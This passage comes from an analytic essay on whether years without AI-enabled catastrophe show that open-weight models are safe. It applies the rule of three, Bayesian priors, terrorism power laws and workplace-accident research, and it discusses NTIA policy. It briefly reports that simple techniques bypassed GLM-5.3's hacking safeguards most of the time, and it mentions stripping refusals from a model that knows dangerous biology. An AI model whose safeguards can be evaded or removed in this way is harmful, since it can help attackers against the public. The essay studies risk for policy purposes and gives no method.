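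People who defend measuring marginal risk reply that without a baseline every release looks dangerous. An open language model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, but so can the internet, and blocking the model would deprive researchers of a useful tool without keeping the information from anyone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues similarly in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) that safety frameworks are especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools."

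This is a good reason to have a baseline, but it does not favor the post-AI one, because the pre-AI world also had search engines and textbooks. A better argument for the post-AI baseline is that a company controls only its own releases, and holding back a model may achieve very little if an equally dangerous one is already public. But somebody has to keep track of the total risk, and a company does not do that by comparing its model only with its competitors' models. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also raises the concern that such comparisons could let companies weaken their standards together. A forecaster estimating the chance of a catastrophe needs the total as well, since an attacker can use any of the models.

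### Both baselines applied

Compared with Photoshop and face-swapping, the first version of Stable Diffusion added a great deal to the risk of NCII. A new image generator with the same abilities would add very little in 2026, because the old model and its sexual variants are still in circulation. Most of the damage such a model can do therefore no longer depends on the next developer's decision, but this does not mean that the harm is small or that the first release was harmless. A model that made convincing videos from a single photograph, when no other open model could, would add more risk.

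The two baselines also give different results for a hazardous capability in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Before releasing the model in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical knowledge and troubleshooting in dangerous biology. Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and that open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. The release therefore added little risk by a post-AI baseline. But the best models on the test came within five points of the estimated score for human experts, and nobody could download anything comparable before modern AI. If high scores translate into real help in a laboratory, the added risk could be large by a pre-AI baseline.

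The comparison with OpenAI's closed model also leaves out that model's safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model's safeguards work, so an analyst would have to test them. Fasano and colleagues report that when Anthropic tested safeguards against misuse for hacking, simple techniques got past those of GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never got past those of Anthropic's own Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.3, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

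The comparison with other open models avoids this problem but has the same one as the asbestos mines. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI could each now defend their releases by citing the others' models. None of the three added much to what the other two had made available, but together they have permanently made this level of biological knowledge available to anyone.

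## What the absence of a catastrophe so far shows

More than a year after OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, nobody appears to have used it or any other open-weight model to help kill large numbers of people. This is evidence that the risk is low, as some people argue, but it is very weak evidence, because the period without a catastrophe is short and open models could not have helped much for most of it.

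### The event that has not happened

The event in question is catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model by someone who would have failed without the model's help.

Known violence involving AI falls far short of that. Tech Against Terrorism, which tracks terrorist activity online, lists more than 30 public cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violent acts. It links them to just over 70 deaths, as the Czech news site Novinky.cz reported in *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI* (2026). Some attackers also used closed models. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) describes the organization's finding that an al-Qaeda-aligned group researched bomb-making with ChatGPT before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

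The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper, Kamachee and others, still treated such an attack as a future event in October 2026. No catastrophe of this kind had come to light by early December. Investigators might mistake a deliberate outbreak for a natural one, or never learn that an attacker had used a model, but they could hardly overlook the deaths.

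### What 4.3 quiet years exclude

Doctors face a similar problem when a new operation has gone well every time. In 1983, James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained how to handle it in an article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Suppose each operation carries a risk *p* of some complication. The chance of *n* operations without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5 percent when *np* is about 3, so

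upper 95 percent bound on *p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, a surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a particular complication can exclude a risk above about 3 percent, in the sense that a higher risk would produce such a run less than one time in 20.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons with more than 30 patients, because the approximation is poor for smaller numbers. This restriction is unnecessary for an event that could happen at any moment at a steady yearly rate. The chance of *t* years without the event is then exactly e^(−rate × *t*), so the bound is 3/*t* even when *t* is small.

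About 4.3 years passed between the release of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and early December 2026. The upper bound is therefore 3/4.3, or about 0.7 catastrophes a year, which is one every 17 months. Hardly anyone in this dispute expected them that often. The rates that people do argue about all fit the record comfortably:

| True rate of catastrophes per year | Chance of 4.3 quiet years |
|---|---|
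| 0.7 | 5 percent |
| 0.1 | 65 percent |
| 0.01 | 96 percent |
| 0.001 | 99.6 percent |

The absence of a catastrophe so far is only about 1.5 times as likely if the annual rate is 1 percent as it is if the rate is 10 percent, and it is almost as likely at 1 percent as at 0.1 percent. Lowering the upper bound on the rate to 1 percent would take 300 years without a catastrophe.

The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. A forecaster who took 0.7 a year as her best guess would expect seven catastrophes in the next decade, although the record gives her no reason to expect even one. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule because multiplying several such bounds compounds their pessimism, and because using the rule to compare risks can lead to incoherent results. For example, a technology with 100 years of use and no catastrophe has a bound of 0.03 a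 year. Comparing the bounds would rank open-weight models as more than 20 times as dangerous, only because they are newer.

### Starting from an estimate

A forecaster usually knows something about a risk before she counts the years without a catastrophe. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that she should use all of that knowledge, and that choosing a high bound to be cautious can backfire in later calculations.

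Suppose she thinks the rate is 1 percent a year, and holds that view as firmly as if she had watched the world for 100 years and seen one catastrophe. (In statistical terms, her prior is a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 100.) The record adds 4.3 years of watching and no catastrophes, so her new estimate is

(1 + 0) / (100 + 4.3) ≈ 0.0096

or 0.96 percent a year. The numbers are invented, but the size of the change is typical for anyone with a reasonably firm opinion. People who hold their views more loosely should move further:

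| Starting estimate | Years of evidence it is worth | Estimate after 4.3 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 100 | 0.96 percent |
| 1 percent | 10 | 0.70 percent |
| 10 percent | 100 | 9.6 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 | 7.0 percent |

If a pessimist and an optimist start with estimates a factor of ten apart and hold them with equal confidence, their estimates are still a factor of ten apart after 4.3 years without a catastrophe. Agreeing to start from ignorance would not settle the matter either, because statisticians have several ways of expressing ignorance, and these can give conflicting answers. For the same 4.3 years, a flat prior on the rate gives an estimate of 23 percent a year, while the Jeffreys prior, another common choice, gives 12 percent.

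Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn in *Beyond the Binary* that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety." Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, since years without a catastrophe should lower most people's estimates of the risk a little. But for someone whose estimate falls from 1 percent to 0.96 percent, the change is too small to affect any decision.

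### Years that should not count

Even that small reduction is too large, because the calculation counts every year since August 2022 equally. Stable Diffusion generates images and could not have helped anyone make a virus, so the absence of a catastrophe in the rest of 2022 is not evidence about how dangerous later models are. The calculation should count only the time during which an open model could have given an attacker decisive help, and its result depends on when that time began.

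| Start of the relevant period | Length | Upper bound on the rate | A firm 1 percent estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | 4.3 years | 0.7 a year | 0.96 percent |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 1.3 years | 2.3 a year | 0.99 percent |
| Not yet | 0 years | None | 1 percent |

The last row may well be right for biology, where high scores on written tests do not establish that a model can give decisive help. In that case, the years without a catastrophe provide no evidence about what will happen once a model that can give such help is public. For hacking, GLM-5.3 had been available for only a little over three months by early December, so the upper bound on the rate is more than ten catastrophes a year.

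The rule of three also assumes a constant rate, and there are good reasons to expect the rate to change. Suppose the annual rate was 0.1 percent in the first year after Stable Diffusion came out and has doubled every year since. The chance of reaching December 2026 without a catastrophe would then have been 98 percent, yet the rate would be 12.8 percent by the eighth year. A forecaster who assumed a constant rate would have lowered her estimate with each year that passed without a catastrophe, even though the risk was rising.

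In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) use the term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience. They think this problem is especially serious for advanced AI because analysts have not imagined many of the ways it could do large-scale harm. They propose developing catastrophic scenarios systematically and combining them with quantitative estimates.

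The rate could rise for reasons that have little to do with the models. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the severity of a success. It concludes that more wars among lesser powers would probably increase the expected harm, mainly by raising the chance of success, though it stresses that this is very uncertain for biological attacks. Four years of evidence from one political climate may therefore be a poor guide to the risk in another.

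Terrorism researchers disagree about how much difference AI itself will make. Bergen (2026), in *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, observes that since September 11, 2001, terrorists have only experimented with crude unconventional weapons that killed few people. He nevertheless expects AI and synthetic biology to let them create pathogens in ways earlier militants could not. He finds the warnings more credible than those of the Bush years because they come from AI industry leaders rather than politicians. That is a fairly weak reason, since company leaders can benefit when people think their products are powerful.

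The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), published in the same journal four months earlier, is more skeptical. It argues that terrorists prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. The Provisional IRA, for instance, built bomb timers out of a Swiss gadget that reminded motorists when their parking was about to expire. The article finds little evidence so far that AI significantly improves terrorists' ability to carry out attacks. If this is right, the rate may stay low for some time, but the reason to expect that comes from what researchers know about terrorists, and four years without a catastrophe would have added little to that knowledge.

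### When silence is informative

Serious attempts are a better measure of evidence than calendar years, because a year in which nobody tries shows almost nothing about what would happen if somebody did. Each attempt is comparable to one of the surgeon's operations. If 300 capable groups had each used an open model in a serious attempt to cause mass death and all had failed, the rule of three would put the chance of success below about 1 percent per attempt. If only three groups had tried and all had failed, the exact calculation would put the upper limit at 63 percent.

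An absence of known cases would have been informative for nudification. A great many people wanted fake nudes, and anyone with a decent computer could run Stable Diffusion, so four years without a known case would have been overwhelming evidence that the model could not make them.

Few people want to cause mass death, and fewer still have been able to act on that desire. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's article, al-Qaeda invested significant resources in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability. The small number of capable attackers keeps the risk down, but it also means we can learn little about the models from the absence of attacks. If a later model supplied the missing skill, the number of capable attackers could rise quickly, and the earlier record would be a poor guide to what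 followed.

Many more people have both the skill and the motive to hack, so several years without a catastrophic attack using open models would be better evidence about hacking. But most criminal hackers want money, and they have little reason to destroy the systems their victims use to pay them.

The absence of known attempts is strong evidence that there were none only if investigators would probably have discovered one. Suppose a forecaster is trying to determine whether there has been one serious attempt or none. If investigators had an 80 percent chance of discovering an attempt, hearing of none multiplies the odds that there were none by 5. If they had a 5 percent chance, it multiplies those odds by only about 1.05.

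Companies that run closed models can discover some attempts at misuse. In September 2026, Anthropic reported finding and blocking five cases of worrying biological research by Claude users (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Even then, the information may not reach anyone who can act on it. Eight months before an attacker shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI blocked the attacker's account but did not alert the police, Novinky.cz reports.

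No company monitors how someone uses a model at home. The NTIA's chapter on *Public Safety* notes that some experts told the agency the "untraceable distribution" of open weights could enable work on weapons. The record of known attempts therefore probably misses more of those involving open models than closed ones. The known attempts that failed or that police interrupted are still informative, but there is no way to tell how many others went unnoticed.

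A more philosophical objection is that people can only observe a history they survived. If a catastrophe had killed everyone, nobody would be alive to record it, so survivors will see a record with no such catastrophe however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, but it could seriously distort the evidence only for an event that killed nearly everyone. The problem is small for most of the events considered here, since even an attack that killed a million people would leave more than 99.9 percent of the world's population alive to record it.

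### The American advice to monitor

If the absence of a catastrophe so far shows so little, governments have to decide on other grounds how to treat open models. The US government considered this question in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), which President Biden had requested in an executive order. The agency received 332 public comments and compared three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to respond, and accepting and perhaps promoting openness.

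NTIA recommended monitoring and advised against restricting the wide availability of weights. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It also thought restrictions would slow safety research and push investment abroad, while doing little to reduce the danger if other countries kept releasing similar models. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* acknowledges that monitoring would require considerable government spending and burden small companies.

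The report identifies a serious weakness in its own advice. The full report recommends that the government demand "significant evidence of risk" before restricting weights, but that evidence "might arise only after" someone has developed or released a model with the dangerous capability. It also observes that restrictions work best before any open model has the capability. A government that waited for harm from an open model would therefore get its evidence after the best time to impose restrictions.

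NTIA's solution is to watch closed models, because open ones tend to match them later. It calls the delay between the two the "policymaking runway." Commenters quoted in NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* gave estimates ranging from six months to a year and a half. The UK AI Security Institute now measures the delay at about four to seven months for hacking. Congress took nearly three years after the release of Stable Diffusion to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act. A delay of a few months is useful only to a government that has already decided how to respond when a closed model reaches a certain level of capability.

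The report's appendix shows how a government might choose its responses in advance. It tracks two indicators of the risk that models will let more people build a weapon. One is how much knowledge a person needs in addition to the model, from a specialized doctorate down to what an average adult knows. The other is where the person can get materials, from heavily regulated suppliers to a local store. A grid matches these indicators to possible responses. Officials could use this method without waiting for an attack, but they would need good tests of what the models enable people to do.

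The executive order defined the models NTIA reviewed partly by size, with a threshold of roughly 10 billion parameters. NTIA notes that people make synthetic child abuse material and NCII with models "well below" that size, and gives the example of Stable Diffusion 3, whose versions range from 800 million to 8 billion parameters. A restriction based on that threshold would have missed the models behind the best-documented harm. It could also miss some dangerous biological models, since NTIA notes that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters. The agency's advice against restrictions was therefore not a judgment on image generators, because most of them were outside its remit.

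Özcan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on developers. They want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate its risks, whereas NTIA wants significant evidence of risk before the government intervenes. Four years without a catastrophe are too little evidence to meet either standard. With no other evidence, Özcan and colleagues would keep a powerful new model closed and NTIA would let its developer release it, because they disagree about whether it is worse to release a dangerous model or to restrict a safe one.

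### How much evidence to require

Some politicians have cited the lack of a catastrophe to argue against regulation. When California was considering SB 1047, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science."

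*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. Companies choose what to disclose, some harms are much harder to study than others, and an unprecedented harm leaves no evidence until it happens. The paper's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Its record helped engineers discount warnings, but nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28 percent, at 95 percent confidence, so the record was weak evidence that the shuttle was safe.

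They also compare calls for more evidence about AI to the tobacco industry's efforts to delay regulation. This comparison is less convincing because by the mid-1960s the industry was trying to cast doubt on strong scientific evidence that smoking was killing people. No comparable evidence exists for mass death caused by open models. Their ozone layer example fits better, because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted them to look for it.

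The 2003 invasion of Iraq is also a warning against acting on poor evidence. Bergen recalls that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped lead the United States to invade, on the basis of false claims by defectors and faulty assumptions by officials. The Combating Terrorism Center's article notes that money and attention spent on a hypothetical attack are unavailable for other threats, including cyberattacks by hostile states, which it describes as potentially both more likely and more damaging than AI-enabled terrorism.

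Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. How much evidence a government should require therefore depends on how burdensome a measure is and how easily the government could reverse it.

Casper and colleagues largely accept this. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 such measures, including registration of advanced models,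 independent risk assessments, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

Banning the release of a model's weights would be substantive regulation under this definition. The paper therefore supports restricting open models less than its criticism of evidence-based policy might suggest. It supports requiring developers to test models and report the results, which many people on the other side also want.

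Their main academic opponents are Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who also worked on the marginal-risk framework, and 16 co-authors. In a 2024 essay, they argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policy. They also called for evaluations, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that the essay did not specify what regulators should do about these measures. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Bommasani helped write, moved the two positions closer together. It interprets evidence broadly as systematic analysis, so a government need not wait for observed harm or a randomized trial, and it recommends several kinds of policy designed to generate evidence.

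The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do while that evidence is being gathered. Waiting for more years without a catastrophe will not help much, because a forecaster whose estimate is now 0.96 percent would lower it only to 0.95 percent after another such year. A year of good experiments on whether models help people do dangerous laboratory work could change her estimate far more.

Open weights also make some of the 15 measures less useful, since a developer cannot monitor or shut down copies on other people's computers. Most of the evidence therefore has to come before release. Anthony Barrett, a commenter whom NTIA cites, proposed that developers first offer a model only through their own servers and release the weights later if no substantial harm has emerged over a sufficient time. A few months without substantial harm would still be a short record, but they would be better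 evidence than the same months after release, because the company could see what people had tried to do.

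## Whether frequent small harms predict rare large ones

Small events can help forecasters estimate the chance of a catastrophe even if none has occurred. Seismologists use small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones will occur. Nudification has produced an enormous number of small harms, which might help forecast catastrophic misuse in the same way. Statisticians have tried this kind of extrapolation with terrorist attacks, and safety researchers with workplace accidents. Their results suggest that small events predict large ones well only if the same causal process produces both.

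### The sizes of terrorist attacks

Clauset and Woodard (2012) asked in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* whether the attacks of September 11, 2001, were a statistical outlier. Most of the 13,274 deadly attacks in their database, which covers the world from 1968 to 2007, killed only a few people. The attack on New York killed 2,749, more than five times as many as the next deadliest, a truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007.

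A power law fits the sizes of the attacks that killed at least ten people. Under a power law, the probability of an event of size *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α), where α is a constant. The chance of an event of size *x* or larger is then proportional to *x*^(−(α − 1)), so events at least *k* times as large are *k*^(α − 1) times rarer. For terrorist attacks α is about 2.4, which makes an attack at least a thousand times larger

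1,000^1.4 = 10^4.2 ≈ 16,000

times rarer. Out of 16,000 attacks that each killed at least ten people, a forecaster should expect about one to kill at least 10,000. The answer depends heavily on the exponent, which Clauset and Woodard could pin down only to within about 0.1. With an exponent of 2.3 the larger attack would be about 8,000 times rarer, and with 2.5 about 32,000 times.

To estimate how likely an attack as large as September 11 had been, they removed it from the data, drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, and fitted a curve to each sample. They then used the curves to calculate the chance of at least one attack that large in 40 years. The power law gave 30 to 35 percent, and two other curves that fit the data about as well gave 19 and 11 percent. Judging from the smaller attacks, an attack of this size was therefore fairly likely, and data from before 2001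 led to a similar conclusion.

The chance of a very large attack also depended on how many attacks there were. Clauset and Woodard estimated that the chance of another attack as large as September 11 from 2012 to 2021 was 4 to 12 percent if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, and 19 to 46 percent if there were 2,000.

This is good evidence that small harms can predict large ones, but the method has limits even for terrorism. The curve describes only attacks that killed at least ten people, which made up about 8 percent of deadly attacks in the last decade of the data. It also mostly reflects explosives, fire and guns, because chemical and biological attacks have been rare at every size. Extending it to a million deaths would take it far beyond any attack on record, and the three curves diverge as the death toll rises.

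Nobody knows why the sizes of attacks follow such a regular pattern. Clauset and Woodard call it a puzzle in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014). They suspect that large attacks come from much the same political and social processes as small ones. Their forecasts also assume that those processes stay the same, which would not hold if an AI model suddenly let many more people make a biological weapon.

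### Heinrich's triangle

Safety researchers have argued about a similar idea since the 1930s, when Herbert Heinrich studied about 50,000 workplace incidents. He concluded that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 incidents that injured nobody. People usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) explains that the theory came to include two claims: that incidents occur in roughly this ratio, and that minor and major injuries have similar causes. If the second claim is true, a company can prevent deaths by preventing minor injuries.

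Heinrich's data are no longer available, so nobody can check the original ratio. A later version of the triangle, described in *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide*, has only ten minor injuries for each major one. The claim about causes matters more than the ratio, and studies of that claim have given mixed results. *Fatal and non fatal occupational accidents* compared 20 fatal accidents with 79 other serious ones and found that the two groups differed in both type and causes.

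The most detailed test is *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020), which followed 27,466 American mines from 2000 to 2012 to see whether incidents in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. Mines where people work more hours have more accidents of every kind, so the researchers calculated each effect with and without an adjustment for hours worked.

| Each additional incident | Chance of a fatal accident the next year | Same, adjusted for hours worked |
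|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.6 times as high | 37 percent higher |
| Injury causing lost or restricted days | 10 percent higher | About 1 percent higher, not significant |
| Other reportable injury | 19 percent higher | About 1 percent higher, not significant |
| Near miss | 8 percent higher | 2 percent higher |

After the adjustment, near misses still predicted deaths, but ordinary injuries did not. The near misses were events such as roof collapses, fires and hoisting equipment failures, which mines must report even when nobody is hurt, and any of them could easily have killed someone. Ordinary injuries came mostly from other causes. Handling materials accounted for about a third of the injuries that led to lost working days, yet it was not among the ten leading causes of death. Moore and colleagues suggest that this difference in causes may explain the result, though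 they warn that the adjustment could hide a real effect.

### The Texas City refinery

On March 23, 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid shot out of a stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, distinguished two kinds of hazard. Personal hazards, such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents, mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process hazards, such as leaks, corrosion and excess pressure, can cause fires and explosions that kill many people at once. BP had worked on personal safety and greatly reduced its injury rates. The panel found that BP had "a false sense of confidence" because it took the lower rates as a sign that it was also controlling process hazards.

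The workplace safety regulator made a related mistake. According to CBS News, federal investigators found that it had focused inspections on sites with high injury rates, which drew attention away from rarer catastrophic accidents.

*Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2007) tested whether injury rates predict major chemical accidents at 1,086 American facilities that stored hazardous chemicals. Facilities that had suffered such an accident had injury rates 24 percent lower than the rest. Differences between industries can produce this pattern without low injury rates causing accidents. Poultry processors, for instance, have many injuries but store far fewer dangerous chemicals than petrochemical plants do. After adjusting for how hazardous each facility was, the researchers found no significant relationship in either direction, only a hint that facilities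 with very high injury rates might have more chemical accidents that hurt people.

These comparisons were between small and large accidents at the same site, under the same managers. The connection between using AI to make fake nudes and using it to make weapons is probably even weaker, because the offenders are different and the models usually are too.

### Nudification and the size of the worst event

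Most nudification incidents harm one person or a few, but some are much larger. The websites that New York prosecutors seized carried the likenesses of 1,200 people. The number of victims per incident may follow a power law. If so, a forecaster could use it to estimate the chance of an incident a thousand times larger, with 1.2 million victims. That would be a terrible event, but the harm would still be fake sexual images, so she couldn't use the same curve to estimate the chance of an epidemic or a chemical attack.

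Nudification has no series of increasingly deadly incidents comparable to the record of terrorism, which includes attacks that killed ten people, fifty people and several hundred. Some victims of nudification may take their own lives, and a larger incident could lead to more suicides, but such an incident would not give anyone a weapon. A mass killing with a model's help would need a different kind of offender and most of the links in the chain described earlier.

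Both sides of the dispute can therefore misuse the nudification record. Anyone who is reassured about weapons because society has coped with fake nudes is repeating BP's mistake of judging one hazard by the record of another. Those who treat millions of fake nudes as a sign that mass death is coming are relying on Heinrich's triangle without showing that the two harms share a cause.

AI incidents in general need the same check. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, that the worst incidents seem to be getting more severe, from invented refund policies in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. This trend is a reason for concern about chatbots, but it is a poor basis for predicting a biological attack, because inventing a refund policy and contributing to someone's death are different kinds of failure.

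The total harm from nudification may still be large, since a million incidents that each harm one person can do as much damage as a single event that harms a million. But total harm is a different measure from the size of the worst event. Under the power law for terrorism, doubling the number of attacks would typically make the deadliest one about 1.6 times as deadly (2^(1/1.4)), because each additional attack is another chance of an extreme result. Doubling the number of fake nudes would roughly double the total harm and might make the largest incident larger, but it would not make mass death more likely.

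Many small harms can also happen at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could cause losses for many customers at the same time. A nudification campaign could be similarly concentrated if, for example, someone used an image model to target everyone in a large city in one week. Some people might reasonably call that a catastrophe. The nudification record would be the right evidence for estimating its probability, but would not help estimate the probability of an attack with a weapon.

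### Which small events are precursors

A precursor of a catastrophe is an event that completes some of the steps toward it but stops short because a later step fails or somebody intervenes. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive-care units in India, describes a near miss similarly: "Only a fortuitous break in the chain of events prevents an injury." By this definition, a roof collapse in an empty mine tunnel is a precursor of a fatal collapse, but a miner's cut hand is not.

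The Texas City refinery explosion also had precursors. The US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 investigation report documents earlier incidents involving the refinery's blowdown systems, which were meant to dispose of released liquid and vapor, and problems during earlier startups of the tower involved in the explosion. BP could have learned more about the risk of an explosion from these incidents than from its injury rates.

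Precursors are useful because they divide a rate that nobody can observe into two parts:

catastrophes per year = precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

Suppose that two groups a year use an open-weight model to reach serious laboratory work on a weapon, and that each has a 1 in 500 chance of causing mass death. The risk of mass death from these groups is then about 0.4 percent a year. Both inputs are invented, but researchers could try to estimate them. A fake nude has effectively no chance of turning into a mass killing, so a million fake nudes add effectively nothing to that risk.

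The table applies the definition to some hypothetical events.

| Event | Is it a precursor of catastrophic misuse? |
|---|---|
| Someone makes a fake nude with an open image model | No, because no further step would lead to mass death |
| Someone strips the refusals from a language model that knows dangerous biology | Barely, because this is an early step and most people who take it do not want to kill anyone |
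| Someone plans an attack with such a model, but a supplier refuses to sell the materials | Yes, because the plan stopped when the supplier intervened |
| A group makes a pathogen with a model's help, but its attempt to release it fails | Yes, and a very serious one, because only the last step failed |

Some experiments measure whether beginners can do laboratory work with a model's assistance. The results can help a forecaster estimate the chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe, but the experiments are not precursors themselves, because nobody in them is trying to attack anyone.

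### What a useful record would contain

The oil and chemical industries had to keep better safety records after the Texas City explosion. Before it, companies typically judged their safety by injuries from slips, trips and falls, according to the Chemical Safety Board's 2025 review, *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*. The board recommended new measures of process safety, and in 2010 the industry adopted a standard that sorts them into four tiers. The upper two are suitable for nationwide public reporting, and the lower two are for use inside each plant. BP now tracks measures such as fires, gas releases and overdue inspections.

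A record of precursors to catastrophic misuse could work in a similar way. For each case, investigators would need to establish how far the person got, what stopped them, which model they used, whether its weights were open, and whether anyone had removed its safeguards. How much the model contributed would be hardest to establish. For example, a plot in which a trained chemist asked a chatbot a few questions is poor evidence of uplift, however deadly the plan was.

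The record would also need to include how much people use AI. In the mines, much of the apparent connection between injuries and deaths disappeared once the researchers allowed for hours worked. Similarly, if plots involving AI doubled while the number of AI users also doubled, the models might not have made anyone more dangerous. Trout and colleagues try to allow for this by comparing an index of AI incidents with an index of AI use. That is much harder for open-weight models, because a download count does not show how often people use the model.

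Some of this information could help an attacker, so public reports might give only the number of cases and the stage each reached, and only investigators would see the technical details. The oil industry has a similar division between public and internal tiers.

The cases would also be hard to collect. Trout and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous reporting system modeled on NASA's for aviation. Anonymous reporting suits accidents, because a pilot who nearly hit another plane usually wants to prevent the next near miss, but someone who tries and fails to commit mass murder will not report it. The record of such attempts would therefore depend on police, laboratory suppliers and the companies that run closed models, so it would miss many users of open weights.

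Even a good record would go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers' statistical models will lag behind frontier AI because the technology changes fast. If ten plots failed because AI models gave bad laboratory advice, we would learn little about a plot that used a better model a year later. The entries that stayed useful longest would be those where something unrelated to the model stopped the attack, such as a supplier's refusal to sell.

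### Careless developers

The two harms are more plausibly connected through the organizations that release the models. A company that was careless with an image generator might be equally careless with a language model that could help someone make a weapon. The models would do harm in different ways, but the same bad management would have contributed to both.

Research on disasters gives some support to the idea that frequent small harms predict rare large ones. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) finds that poor perception of risk contributed to events as different as the Challenger explosion and the 2008 financial crisis. It argues that other common preconditions of disaster, including constant rushing and weak internal controls, are widespread in the technology industry.

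Stability AI may have shown such a weakness if, as Kamachee and colleagues suspect, it put sexual images back into Stable Diffusion's training data to satisfy users. Anyone deciding how far to trust the company with a more dangerous model should take this into account. The question also matters in practice because some companies make both kinds of model. Alibaba, for instance, releases the video generator Wan and the Qwen language models.

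But the pressure on a developer depends on what its customers want. A company that loosened its restrictions on nudity under pressure might keep those on biology, because few customers would complain that a general-purpose chatbot lacked information about dangerous viruses. Hacking is closer to the nudification case, because legitimate customers want that ability.

A good record on nudification should offer little reassurance either. The chemical facilities with low injury rates were no less likely to have a major accident after the researchers controlled for how hazardous the facilities were. Kroll and colleagues describe a similar error at Boeing, which argued that a new system on its 737 MAX was safe because it had worked well on a military tanker. The system worked differently on the MAX in important ways, and fatal crashes followed. A developer that has kept its image generator free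 of abuse might likewise know very little about biological weapons.

Carelessness also affects only a developer's own decisions, not how many people want to commit mass murder or whether they can do the laboratory work. Kroll and colleagues want companies to manage their existing systems more safely. They do not use their argument to forecast catastrophes, and they reject treating hypothetical future AI as a danger in itself.

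Researchers could test the connection among AI developers as Elliott and colleagues did among chemical plants. They could compare how well each developer had protected its image models against sexual abuse with how thoroughly it had tested its language models for biological hazards before release. The results would be imprecise because few companies release highly capable open-weight models of both kinds. Still, a strong correlation would give regulators a reason to look more closely at the language models of any company whose image generator had caused widespread abuse.

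## Tests, trials and attempted attacks

Researchers have also studied catastrophic misuse directly by testing whether AI helps people do dangerous biology, trying to make an open-weight model as harmful as possible, and collecting cases in which people sought a model's help with weapons. Most of this work concerns what a model can do for its user.

### Plans on paper

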